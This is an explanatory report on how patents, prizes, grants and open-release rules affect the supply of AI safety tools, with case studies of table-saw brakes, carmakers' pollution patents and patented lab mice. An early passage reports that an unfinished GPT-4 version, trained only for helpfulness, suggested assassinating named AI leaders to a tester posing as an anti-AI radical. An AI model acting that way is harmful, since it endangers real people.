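# Intellectual property and incentives for AI safety research: how patents, prizes, grants and open release affect the supply of safety tools

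## Why safety tools are undersupplied, and what each incentive does

An AI safety tool is software, a method or a dataset that people use to make an AI system safer or to find out how safe it is. Examples include a set of test questions that shows whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, a filter that blocks dangerous requests to the chatbot, and the training method in which human raters compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Tests of what an AI system can do, or of how it behaves, are called evaluations.

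Safety tools can be expensive to make but cost almost nothing to copy, which makes them hard to sell. Governments can give the maker a patent or legally protect its trade secrets. Governments and private funders can also offer a prize, pay for the work in advance with a grant, or require the maker to release the result for free. The choice affects both whether anyone builds the tool and how many people can use it, and a policy that helps with one can hurt the other.

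Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use leaves no less for others. The nerve-agent questions are non-rival because a second company can run them on its own chatbot without taking them from the first. A good is excludable if its owner can keep out people who do not pay. Safety tools differ in how excludable they are. A company can run its filter on its own servers and sell monthly access, but any competent engineer can use a training method it has published, unless the method is patented. A spillover is a benefit to people who did not pay for the work. Safety tools can have large spillovers because the people a nerve agent would have killed are seldom customers of the company that ran the test.

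Many safety tools are dual-use, meaning they can also be used to cause harm or to build more capable AI. Training on human ratings is one example. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained with this method to be as helpful as possible, but not yet to be harmless. A tester found that it tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI later used the same method to train the model to refuse such requests.

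### Invention as the production of information

The standard account of why markets supply too little research comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which treats invention as the production of information. Passing on information costs little, so the efficient price for information that already exists is close to zero. At that price, nobody recovers the cost of discovering it. Without legal protection, the discoverer cannot charge much more anyway, because the first buyer can reproduce the information and sell it for less.

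Buyers cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and once they have it they need not pay. For example, customers cannot tell whether a firm's test questions for chatbots are any good without seeing them, but once the firm shows them the questions, they have them without paying.

Property rights help, but Arrow doubted that they could ever help enough. Suppose someone finds, after long testing, that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose should pay for the finding. So should another inventor who hears of it and tests related metals, and so should anyone who profits from what that inventor finds. No patent office could track all these uses, so patent laws cover only a narrow part of the knowledge an inventor contributes.

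Arrow expected private firms to underinvest in research because it is risky, because they capture only part of its value, and because a finding costs the same to produce however many people use it. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose output is used mainly in further research. Letting firms charge for their information encourages them to invest, but he saw that to exactly the extent they succeed in charging, some people who could have used the information at no cost to anyone go without it. Most disagreements about patents on research tools are about whether underinvestment or underuse is the larger loss.

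In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) applies similar reasoning to the large AI developers. He lists an undersupply of safety research among the industry's distortions and attributes it to fixed, upfront costs and considerable spillovers. A fixed cost is the same whether one company uses the result or a hundred do, so a company acting alone pays the full cost and gains only its own share of the benefit. Trout works for an AI insurance company and goes on to argue for compulsory insurance against catastrophic AI accidents, but his explanation of the undersupply does not depend on that proposal.

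### How each incentive works

Arrow's argument shows that inventors need some reward beyond what an open market gives them, but it doesn't settle which reward. Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, analyzed the choice among patents, prizes and research contracts. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, credit Wright with the first formal treatment of how that choice depends on who knows what. They argue that if firms and governments could both see the cost and value of every possible invention, there would be no case for patents. The government would pick the best projects, pay for them on delivery out of taxes, and let everybody use the results. The case for patents depends on firms knowing things about cost and value that the government does not.

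**A patent** lets its owner forbid others to use an invention for a limited time, normally 20 years from filing. Users pay for the invention through licence fees or higher prices, but only once it exists and only if they want it. No official has to decide beforehand whether it is worth having, because the inventor risks their own money on it. Gallini and Scotchmer add that it is often fair for users to bear the cost, since taxpayers might well object to paying for the development of computer games. The drawback is what economists call deadweight loss, the benefit lost when people who would use the invention for free will not pay the owner's price. Gallini and Scotchmer compare monopoly pricing to a tax on a single market, which most economists think more wasteful than a broad tax that raises the same sum. A patent also works only if its owner can prove infringement in court.

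**A trade secret** is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret. The owner pays for the work and earns the money back by having a better product than its rivals, or by licensing the secret to firms that sign nondisclosure agreements. Outsiders don't need to know what the tool is worth, but they can't use or check it unless the owner agrees. Arrow noted that secrets still leak, because products reveal something of how they work and employees change jobs.

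**An inducement prize** is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever meets a stated goal. The sponsor pays only after delivery, so contestants must fund the work themselves until then. Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, show that if a court can verify what an invention is worth, a prize can match the profit from a patent. This gives the inventor the same incentive as a patent, but society benefits more because everyone may use the result. Shavell and van Ypersele identify the government's need for information as a principal difficulty with rewards, and suggest that the government might base them on sales. But a safety tool that its maker gives away has no sales to count, and the accidents it prevented are hard to measure.

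Maurer and Scotchmer describe further problems with prizes. A prize that is too small may leave good ideas unfunded, and one that is too large attracts too many competitors. Contestants have to believe that the sponsor will pay, but a sponsor who already has the invention has an incentive to find fault with it. The prize must also cover the cost of failed attempts. By the drug industry's own estimate, fewer than one in five of its projects ended in a successful drug, so a reward that goes only to the successes would have to be at least five times the average cost of an attempt. Finally, an inventor who produces something better than the sponsor asked for may abandon the contest. John Hyatt developed celluloid in the 19th century to win a billiard-ball maker's prize for an ivory substitute, but patented it instead when he saw how many other uses it had.

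**A grant** pays for work before or during the research. The sponsor carries the risk of failure and has to judge a proposal, since there is no product yet. Researchers typically have no obligation to deliver. Gallini and Scotchmer explain that they don't just keep the money and skip the work, because their next grant depends on what they did with the last one. Arrow made much the same defence of military research contracts, which paid a firm's costs plus a fixed fee. He argued that the firms could not have borne the risk themselves, and that poor work hurt their chances of another contract.

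Charles Hitch, a RAND colleague whose comment appears with Arrow's chapter, was less satisfied with how the military paid for development. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps announced what sort of aircraft it wanted, manufacturers built prototypes with their own money, and the winner got a production contract. By the time Hitch was writing, the Air Force chose a winner from drawings and then paid for the development. The companies risked none of their own money, and they promised more than they could deliver. The Air Force had in effect replaced a prize with a grant. It did so because a new vehicle had come to cost between half a billion and two billion dollars to develop, which no manufacturer could stake on a contest. The same problem bears on expensive AI research.

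**An open-release rule** is a condition in a prize, grant or law that requires or rewards publishing a tool under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The rule determines who may use the tool, but any funding has to come from the prize, grant or law it is part of. Dual-use tools call for exceptions. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers consider sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing the risks of AI.

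### A worked example

Suppose five AI developers would each gain $4 million from a new safety tool, through fewer accidents and fewer lost customers. Ten small users, such as university groups and start-ups, would gain $1 million each. The developers' use of the tool would also prevent $30 million of harm to outsiders. The tool is then worth $20 million + $10 million + $30 million = $60 million.

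Suppose the tool costs 12 to build. Society would be 48 better off with it, but a developer that built it for its own use would spend 12 to gain 4, so none does. The five developers together would gain 20 and could split the cost at 2.4 each. But each would do better still if the other four paid, and any agreement has to overcome that temptation. A mutual insurer owned by the developers, the kind Trout favours, might be one way to pool the money.

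With a patent, the builder can license the tool to its four rivals for 3.5 each. Including its own gain of 4, it earns 4 + 14 = 18, a profit of 6. Each rival gains 0.5 after paying the fee, and the outsiders get their 30 for free. The ten small users don't buy a license, because the tool is worth only 1 to each of them, so 10 of value is lost even though serving them would have cost nothing. If the builder charged everyone 1, the small users would buy licenses and it would still earn 4 + 4 + 10 = 18. But it has no reason to do so, because any fee between 3.5 and 4 earns it more.

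Now suppose the cost is 25. The rivals will pay at most 4 each, which gives the builder 4 + 16 = 20, so a patent doesn't bring in enough to cover the cost. The tool is still worth 60, but half of that goes to outsiders, and licensees won't pay for benefits to outsiders. A builder that could charge the developers 4 and the small users 1 would get 30 in all and go ahead. To do that, the builder would have to know what each customer gains and stop the small users from passing the tool on. If the cost is above 30, no set of fees can cover it.

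A prize can get the tool built in both versions. Because the winner will also use the tool, a prize above 8 is enough if the tool costs 12, and a prize above 21 is enough if it costs 25. This assumes that a single contestant tries and is sure to succeed. If half of all attempts fail, the prize has to exceed 20 in the cheap version and 46 in the expensive one. If two contestants each spend 25 and both succeed, 25 of the spending is wasted. The sponsor also has to know that outsiders benefit, because the developers' benefit of 20 alone wouldn't justify paying for a tool that costs 25.

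A grant of 12 or 25 has the same effect if it requires open release. If half of all attempts fail, a funder who pays 25 gets an even chance of a benefit of 60, which is worth 30 on average, so the grant is still worthwhile. Without the release condition, the grantee may patent the tool and charge 3.5 for it, which would shut out the small users even though the public has already paid for the tool.

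Compulsory free release without funding achieves nothing in either version, because a developer that must give the tool away is back to spending 12 or 25 to gain 4. At a cost of 12, the rule does harm, because it removes the licence fees that would have got the tool built. Applied to a finished tool that the owner was licensing at 3.5, the rule would bring in the ten small users and add 10, but later developers would expect the same treatment and have less reason to build.

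| Arrangement | Net gain to everyone if the tool costs 12 | Net gain if it costs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 0 (not built) | 0 (not built) |
| Patent, one fee for all | 38 | 0 (not built) |
| Prize with open release | 48 | 35 |
| Grant with open release | 48 | 35 |
| Compulsory free release, no money | 0 (not built) | 0 (not built) |

The table makes prizes and grants look better than they are, because it assumes a sponsor who knows all the numbers and a tax system that wastes nothing. Economists have looked for ways to get the numbers from the market instead. Maurer and Scotchmer describe one that Michael Kremer proposed in 1998. The government takes over the patent and auctions it among rival firms, whose bids reveal what they think it is worth. It then usually puts the invention in the public domain and pays the inventor a multiple of the winning bid, but occasionally it sells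 the patent so that bidders take the auction seriously. This might work tolerably well for a new drug. For the safety tool, the bids would reflect what licences can earn. They would leave out the benefit of 30 to outsiders, which is the hardest number to find, and the government would have to judge that benefit itself when setting the multiple.

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give companies a tax credit for 25% of what they spend on AI safety and security research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the previous year and publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them. If the whole cost of the tool qualified, the credit would cut it from 12 to 9 for the cheaper version and from 25 to 18.75 for the more expensive one. A developer that gives the tool away still gains only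 4, so with the credit alone it wouldn't build either version. If the developer could also patent the tool, which the proposal does not rule out, the more expensive version would be worth building, because a fee just under 4 would earn the developer nearly 20, though the small users would still get nothing.

### When one company supplies many

The developers in the example are equals who might share a tool. In much of the AI industry, though, one company trains a large model and many others build products on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) analyses this arrangement with a game-theoretic model in which one provider serves several competing firms. Tsoy illustrates it with travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers their costs but occasionally does damage, for instance by giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled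 booking. In the main version of the model, the agencies bear the cost of such accidents and the provider bears none of it.

Events run in a fixed order. The provider decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm separately over the fee for access. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally the firms compete by choosing how much to produce. A firm's cost per unit of output is

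$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the amount of safety data the provider trains on and $k$ is the amount the firm adds. The cost with a perfectly trained model is $a$, the penalty for imperfect training is $b$, and $\beta$ measures how fast more data reduces accidents. The exponent $\rho$, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because that data fits each firm's task less closely than the firm's own. The provider's safety work is non-rival, since it helps every firm at once, while a firm's own work helps only that firm.

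Each firm has a level of safety it is willing to pay for, and it buys whatever part of that the provider has not already supplied. The provider earns money only from access fees, and bargaining leaves it with a share of what its safety work is worth to the firms. It has already spent the money on that work by the time it bargains, so the expense does not raise the fee it can negotiate. If the firms pay a flat subscription and still do some safety training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects $\phi^{1/(1-\rho)}$ of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profits, where $\phi$ is the provider's bargaining power from 0 to 1. With $\phi$ and $\rho$ both at one half, it collects a quarter of that amount.

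In that range the firms fill the gap themselves, so the finished products are no less safe, but they cost more because each firm pays separately for work the provider could have done once. Where it would be best for the provider to do all the safety work, total safety can also fall short. Tsoy observes that the firms would gladly pay jointly for more, but they can't do that through fees each negotiates alone. The five developers had the same problem, and it persists here even though the supplier can exclude anyone who does not pay.

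Competition among the firms can instead raise safety spending. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more and takes customers from its rivals. Because part of its gain is their loss, each firm spends more on safety than the firms would choose together. If there are enough firms and their products are similar enough, they spend more than would be best for firms and consumers combined. Tsoy derives a condition for this, with similarity measured from 0 to 1. Three firms are enough at 0.8, while eight are needed at 0.5. But competition also reduces profits, and firms with low profits invest less, so adding firms can also lower safety spending. Arrow had found a related effect for inventions in general. A monopolist gains less from a cost-saving invention than an inventor who can license it to a competitive industry, because the monopolist was already making profits.

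Of the policies Tsoy considers, a subsidy to the provider most directly addresses the gap in its incentives, and the regulator could recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards and audits also raise safety investment, or at least do not lower it, but they reduce profits. A strict enough rule could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk and covers smaller errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. Its main measure of welfare counts profits and what consumers gain from their purchases, but not the harm from accidents. In the worked example, this would include the gains of developers and other paying users but omit the outsiders' 30. The result that competition can lead to more safety spending than is efficient may well hold for errors such as bad booking advice, but it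 gives no reason to expect enough spending on catastrophic risks such as nerve agents.

### Safety work that companies pay for anyway

AI companies do a fair amount of safety research without a patent, prize or grant to repay them, partly because it improves what they sell. An AI system that does what its developer intends is more useful as well as less dangerous. Guest and colleagues concluded in 2023 that governments and charities should therefore fund research that reduces large-scale risk a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness, because funding for other safety research might merely replace what companies would have spent themselves.

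*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback, and 24% were about understanding what goes on inside a model. It also assesses whether each line of research would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. For example, training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique, turned out to make chatbots more helpful.

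Three areas had few papers or none: deliberately building small models that misbehave, so that researchers can try out remedies on them; the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another; and systems that are safe by design, for example because of a formal proof. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more reason to work on these areas. They counted only published papers, which is a serious limit because companies have commercial reasons to keep some results to themselves, and their figures describe the industry as it stood in mid-2024. The figures are still a helpful test of the theory, because companies published many papers in the field with an obvious payoff for their products and few or none in the three areas where the benefits would mostly go to others.

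Figures on the resources companies devote to safety are scarcer than papers. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some of its own in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026). For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Computing power is also an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people than on machines, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (Business Today, 2026). For comparison, OpenAI promised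 20% of its computing power to a new safety team in 2023, and Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the company disbanded the team less than a year later.

One week at one company shows that a developer which presents itself as putting safety first spends something on it unprompted, but not whether 6% is too little. The same company is unsure what it gets in return. Wang and Soni, also of Reuters, read the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale later that September. The company told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, called the work "resource-intensive", and said safety had to compete with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. It also said it believed "the market will reward" building reliable and secure AI. A company has to use its prospectus both to warn investors and to attract them, so neither statement is strong evidence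 alone. The filing did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, so outsiders cannot check the second statement against the first.

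## Safety inventions before AI: table-saw brakes and car exhaust controls

AI companies publish too little about their safety spending to show how patents or free sharing affect it. Two older industries, table saws and cars, have fuller records. SawStop, a small company, patented a brake for table saws and used its patents against a competitor, and officials criticised it for keeping the invention to itself. The large American carmakers agreed to share their pollution-control patents with one another without charge, and the government sued them, partly over the way they shared the patents.

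### SawStop's brake

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. SawStop's system puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Contact with skin changes the signal, which triggers a brake. The brake stops the blade, and the blade's momentum then pulls it below the table. Afterwards the user has to replace the brake cartridge (about $95) and the blade ($30 to $90). Metal and very wet wood also set off the brake, so users have to switch it off to cut them.

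The most detailed figures come from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's proposed rule, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). Commission staff pushed a rubber probe simulating a finger into a spinning SawStop blade at one metre per second. The cuts were 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep, and cuts shallower than about 4 millimetres usually heal without complications. SawStop told the Commission that its brake had fired more than 7,000 times in use without a severe injury.

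CPSC estimated that 49,176 table-saw blade injuries needed medical treatment in 2017. Hospital emergency departments treated about 26,500 of them, including about 2,800 amputations. CPSC put the yearly cost at $3.97 billion, more than two-thirds of it for pain and suffering, which the agency values from jury awards. Since 2010 the industry's voluntary standard has called for an improved blade guard, but people remove guards to see the cut or because some cuts can't be made with one on. Emergency departments treated about 30,000 blade injuries in both 2010 and 2021.

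SawStop's founders invented the brake in 1999, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*, and saws with it went on sale in 2004. Licensing it to the companies that already made most of the saws would have spread it fastest, but that did not happen. In 2023 CPSC could name only three firms that had ever sold saws with such a system in the United States: SawStop and two others with their own designs. Manufacturers said SawStop had refused to license its technology, Stuart (2024) reported in *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*. They had a motive to blame SawStop, because they faced a rule that would have forced them to fit such devices.

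Whoever was at fault, there was little money to bargain over, because a saw maker gains from a licence only what its customers will pay for the brake. Small portable bench saws make up about 79% of sales and start at under $150, while SawStop's cheapest saw cost $900. The brake's parts account for little of that gap, since they added $58 to $74 to the cost of a saw in 2012. But a light saw also needs a redesign, and often a stronger frame, to survive the jolt when the blade stops. The CPSC expected the cheapest bench saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more.

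CPSC's figures imply that roughly one bench saw in 18 injures someone during its ten-year life, and that these injuries cost an average of about $3,500 per saw sold. This suggests that buyers should have been willing to pay for the brake, but most chose saws without it. They may have underrated the danger or thought themselves more careful than average, or CPSC may have set too high a dollar value on pain. The brake's benefit would have gone largely to buyers rather than spilling over to others, since the person who loses a finger is often the one who bought the saw.

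In April 2003, before SawStop's saws were on sale, Stephen Gass and others associated with the company petitioned CPSC to make this kind of protection compulsory. The agency took until 2011 to open a formal proceeding and until 2017 to propose a rule, which would have allowed a saw to cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into the test probe. Underwriters Laboratories, which publishes the voluntary standard, held ballots in 2015 and 2016 on adding a similar requirement, and both failed.

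By then SawStop had a competitor in the German toolmaker Bosch, whose REAXX saw used a small explosive charge to drop the blade out of the way. In CPSC's tests it did about as well as SawStop's, with cuts of 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres. It was also cheaper to reset, because the blade survived and a $100 cartridge lasted two firings. In July 2015 SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents. In January 2017 the commission found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents and barred it from importing and selling the saw. Less than four months later, CPSC proposed to make such devices compulsory.

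### Whether the brake needed patents

SawStop was a newcomer, and the large toolmakers had little reason to develop a brake themselves, since table saws probably brought in less than 1% of their revenue. Secrecy would not have protected the brake, because anyone can buy a saw and take it apart. Without patents, a big manufacturer could have waited to see whether the brake sold and then copied it. Pro Tool Reviews' *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public* reports that Matt Howard, an executive of SawStop's parent company, told the CPSC in 2024 that the company had been ahead of its competitors and had a right to profit from its innovation.

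However, SawStop sold complete saws at the top of the price range, and a few years' head start might have been reward enough. Two other companies, Bosch and the Felder Group, also worked out how to protect a hand from a blade. Felder's system senses a hand before it touches the blade and pulls the blade down with electromagnets. But both companies followed SawStop, which had already shown that the idea worked and that some woodworkers would pay for it. Their systems are better evidence that a second company would have built such a device than that anyone would have gone first. The most likely reading is that patents helped bring the first brake to market but later kept a cheaper one from being sold.

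### How the patents affected the proposed rule

A mandate can make a patent much more valuable. Normally a saw maker will pay no more for a licence than the brake adds to its profits. Once the law requires a brake, a maker that can neither get a licence nor design around the patents must stop selling table saws. The most it would pay for a licence therefore rises to its whole profit from table saws. SawStop's petition thus served the company as well as the public, and critics could always point to the company's gain.

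Manufacturers, woodworkers and the government's advocate for small business told CPSC that the rule would create a monopoly. CPSC replied that the rule set a performance test open to any technology, and that a mandate would encourage new designs. It also proposed giving companies 36 months to comply, rather than the 180 days the law normally allows at most, so that they could invent alternatives or negotiate licences. Some commenters wanted the agency to open up the patents, but it had no power to license patents or control prices. It admitted that small manufacturers would probably need a licence from a competitor and might leave the market if they could not get one on acceptable terms.

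CPSC estimated the rule's net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. It followed standard practice in leaving out royalties, because they only transfer money between parties, but this means the estimate doesn't address the manufacturers' concern. The range also looks somewhat too high, because CPSC said it assumed the brakes would prevent 90% of injury costs but counted all of them in its final table. Using the 90% figure lowers the range to about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. The improved guards raise a bigger doubt about the estimate. CPSC's study of injuries in 2017 found the risk about seven times higher on saws without them, which is hard to reconcile with the flat injury totals. CPSC conceded that if the guards do work that well, the rule's net benefit might even be slightly negative.

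On 28 February 2024, SawStop (2024) promised to dedicate US patent 9,724,840 to the public on the day the rule took effect. The patent is broadly worded and runs until 2033, and the company noted that opponents had called it their key obstacle to making safer saws. The offer did not satisfy CPSC commissioners Feldman and Dziak (2024), who pointed out in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop's Intention to Act as a "Gatekeeper"* that it covered one of more than 100 patents. SawStop had also just sued Felder. The lawsuit weakened the case for the rule, because CPSC had cited Felder's system, a possible competitor, as evidence that manufacturers would have alternatives. The system was already a weak example, since Felder sold it only on saws costing more than $25,000.

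Commissioner Trumka thought the patent argument was a distraction. In CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule*, he argued that the estimate of $2.32 billion in net benefits already assumed that companies would struggle to get licences or have to invent something new. He objected instead to the three-year delay, which he said would mean another 150,000 severe injuries. That figure is roughly the number of all medically treated blade injuries over three years, many of them not severe, but he was right that the delay would mean more severe injuries. CPSC had chosen the delay largely because one supplier dominated the technology.

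In August 2025 CPSC announced that it would drop the rule. Feldman, by then the acting chairman, said the agency would not spend its resources on rules that reduce consumer choice or give foreign competitors an unfair advantage. SawStop has a German owner, but Feldman was speaking about a group of proposals. The formal withdrawal appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 September, and any further attempt would have to start with a new proposal. The same notice withdrew proposed rules on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters. The patents gave opponents their best argument, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the agency's new leadership was cutting back regulation generally.

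### The carmakers' agreement

In the early 1950s it became clear that cars were a main cause of smog. On 1 July 1955 the carmakers signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution-control devices royalty-free. According to Judge Real (1973), in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the companies also had to exchange all their technical data on the devices, and none could publish development results or offer a device to the public unless the others consented.

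In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade group, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. According to The Pop History Dig, the government alleged a sixteen-year conspiracy to prevent and delay the use of pollution controls. It charged that the companies had stopped competing to develop the equipment, install it, and buy patents on it from outsiders.

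Free sharing can slow invention even if nobody intends it to. The carmakers were in the same position as the five developers under compulsory free release. A company that paid to develop a better exhaust control would have to give the design to its rivals for free, so it would gain nothing by being first. Even if the design would save a single company more than it cost to develop, each company would do better to wait for another to pay.

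The rule on consent removed a different incentive. Exhaust controls did not make a car more attractive to its buyer, so the main pressure on carmakers came from government. Each company would otherwise have worried that a rival would announce a working device and that regulators would then require one from everybody. The rule removed that worry by preventing any company from announcing a device alone. The alleged agreement on outside patents would also have discouraged independent inventors, because buyers who don't bid against one another pay less.

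The carmakers replied that they could not have solved the problem separately, and each claimed major contributions to the controls then in use. Their argument has some merit. Companies that pool their results avoid paying for the same experiment several times, and a problem that earns nobody a profit may get little attention unless companies work on it together.

Carmakers also had bad memories of patents. *Patents and Competition in the Automobile Industry*, written in the late 1940s by a consulting economist to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, recounts how the patent lawyer George Selden applied for a patent on a petrol-driven car in 1879 and drew out the process until 1895, by which time others had built the industry. An association of licensed manufacturers then used his patent to decide who could make cars. It turned Henry Ford away and backed efforts to enforce the patent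 against him, until an appeals court ruled in 1911 that his cars did not infringe. The economist thought that carmakers had since come close to the best possible way of handling patents. He wrote before the smog agreement, but his account explains why sharing patents might have seemed sensible to carmakers in 1955.

No court decided which side was right. According to the federal district court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), a grand jury investigated for eighteen months and returned no indictment. The government and the companies then spent eight months negotiating a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. States and cities objected because a judgment after a trial would have helped them claim triple damages. The companies refused to admit liability in any settlement, and the court approved the decree without an admission in October 1969.

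Private plaintiffs and state governments brought their own cases, which contain the most specific allegations of delay. One allegation concerned crankcase ventilation, which sends gases that leak past the pistons back into the engine to be burned. The plaintiffs said that carmakers could have fitted it to 1960 models but held it back until the 1961 models in California and the 1963 models elsewhere. Judge Real assumed for the sake of argument that there had been some agreement to delay, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove it. He still dismissed their claims, ruling that antitrust law exists to restore competition and could not be used to make the companies clean up the air.

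Real called the joint effort "less than spectacular" and wrote that some companies had often used the agreement for selfish ends, but he held that the cross-licence was not illegal in itself. By 1973 even the plaintiffs conceded that the carmakers were "competing like crazy" on pollution controls. That fits the government's theory that the agreement had held them back, but the much stricter emission limits Congress passed in 1970 would have pushed them to compete either way.

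The original decree stopped the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California later relaxed the decree. Its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed joint research but still banned agreements to delay emission-control devices. It also required the carmakers to give a royalty-free license to anyone who asked for the patents they had shared under the 1955 agreement.

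The judgment answered a case about free sharing by requiring more of it, but it treated old and new inventions differently. The compulsory licences covered only patents issued or applied for before the 1969 decree. Opening those to everyone could not discourage work that the companies had already done. Carmakers had to send the Justice Department any agreement to share patents they had yet to acquire, because promising to give away future inventions weakens the incentive to make them. The modified judgment was to expire after five years, and like the original it settled the case without a trial or any finding of fact.

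### What carries over to AI

An AI system that helps someone make a nerve agent is closer to a car exhaust than to a table saw, because most of the people it endangers did not buy it. A patent on a tool that prevents such harm will earn little unless the law requires developers to use it, and such a law would give the patent owner the kind of power that saw makers feared. A legislature that wants to require a patented AI safety tool would do well to settle the licence terms first. CPSC could not settle such terms for table-saw brakes, and SawStop's offer came more than twenty years after its petition.

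The evidence for an AI safety mandate would also be much weaker. CPSC could count injuries in hospital records and test the brake by pushing a rubber finger into a blade. Smog was harder to trace to any one car, but people could see it. An AI safety tool may have to prevent a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, and close calls inside companies may never become public. Regulators would have to rely on evaluations and expert judgement, whereas CPSC had decades of injury data and still did not get its rule adopted.

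Software is far easier to share than a saw brake. If SawStop had given up all its patents, other companies would still have had to redesign their saws and pay for the parts. An AI safety filter or a set of test questions needs no such work, so free release does more good. Patents on AI methods are also harder to enforce, because a patent owner can't easily find out how a competitor trained its model, whereas customs officers can stop infringing saws at the border.

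The carmakers' case is relevant to sharing arrangements among AI companies, but less so for safety work that also improves their products. Training on human feedback made chatbots more helpful as well as safer, so a company had reason to pursue it even if competitors would learn the method. Exhaust controls gave carmakers no such benefit, and much of the research on catastrophic risk gives AI companies none either. If companies promised to share all future results of that research, each might wait for the others to do it, unless they also agreed to split the cost. A rule that nobody may publish without the others' consent would be worse, because the company with the weakest safeguards could stop the rest from showing that better ones were possible.

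## Opening research tools: engineered mice and the human genome

SawStop's patents kept a rival's saw off the market. Patents and contracts can also stop researchers from using an invention to discover something else. Economists call this kind of work, which builds on an earlier invention or tool, follow-on research. These restrictions matter for AI evaluations because test questions and testing software are largely tools for further research.

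It is hard to measure how much follow-on research an owner's restrictions prevent. Owners tend to restrict the tools they expect to be valuable, so a restricted tool may attract more research than a free one even if the restrictions discourage research. The best evidence comes from cases where access changed abruptly. Nobody seems to have published a study of such a change for AI models, datasets or software yet, but there are good ones in biology.

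### DuPont's mice

In the 1980s biologists learned to alter the genes of mice precisely, which let them engineer mice with human diseases and study them. Knock-out mice lack a particular gene. The OncoMouse, which Harvard scientists developed partly with DuPont's money, carries an added gene that makes it prone to cancer. Cre-lox, DuPont's own invention, lets researchers switch off a gene in one tissue only. Patents covered all three methods. The University of Utah never enforced its patent on knock-out mice, and the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse breeder in Maine, supplied them at roughly cost. DuPont controlled the patents on the OncoMouse and Cre-lox and enforced them.

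A laboratory needed a licence to use or share one of DuPont's mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) describes the terms. Laboratories had to report to DuPont every year on their experiments and limit informal swaps with colleagues. DuPont also got "reach-through" rights, a share of the revenue from any commercial product that resulted. Few institutions signed, and some biologists passed mice around against their universities' advice. In 1992 the Jackson Laboratory's director announced that he would supply OncoMice without a licence. Cre-lox mice were harder to get, and colleagues who had one often wanted co-authorship in return. Making a new mouse took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patent.

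The restrictions also affected scientists who had no interest in patents. In 1994 Klaus Rajewsky's laboratory in Cologne created a mouse in which researchers could turn on a mutation at a chosen time and in a chosen cell type. Rajewsky expected laboratories all over the world to use it, but DuPont slowed its spread, according to Jaffe's *Ongoing battle over transgenic mice*.

After years of complaints, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, negotiated new terms. The Cre-lox agreement, NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998), took effect on 1 July 1998. It lets NIH and the non-profit institutions it funds use the patent free of charge for noncommercial research. It excludes work on plants, creating large libraries of altered mouse stem cells, and anything done for the direct benefit of a company. Non-profit laboratories may not pass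 the mice on to third parties, and a company that wants them must pay DuPont for a licence. DuPont separately allowed the Jackson Laboratory to breed and distribute Cre-lox mice, as Russo reported in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*. A second agreement, NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999), set similar terms for the OncoMouse and explicitly barred laboratories from using it to test compounds for companies.

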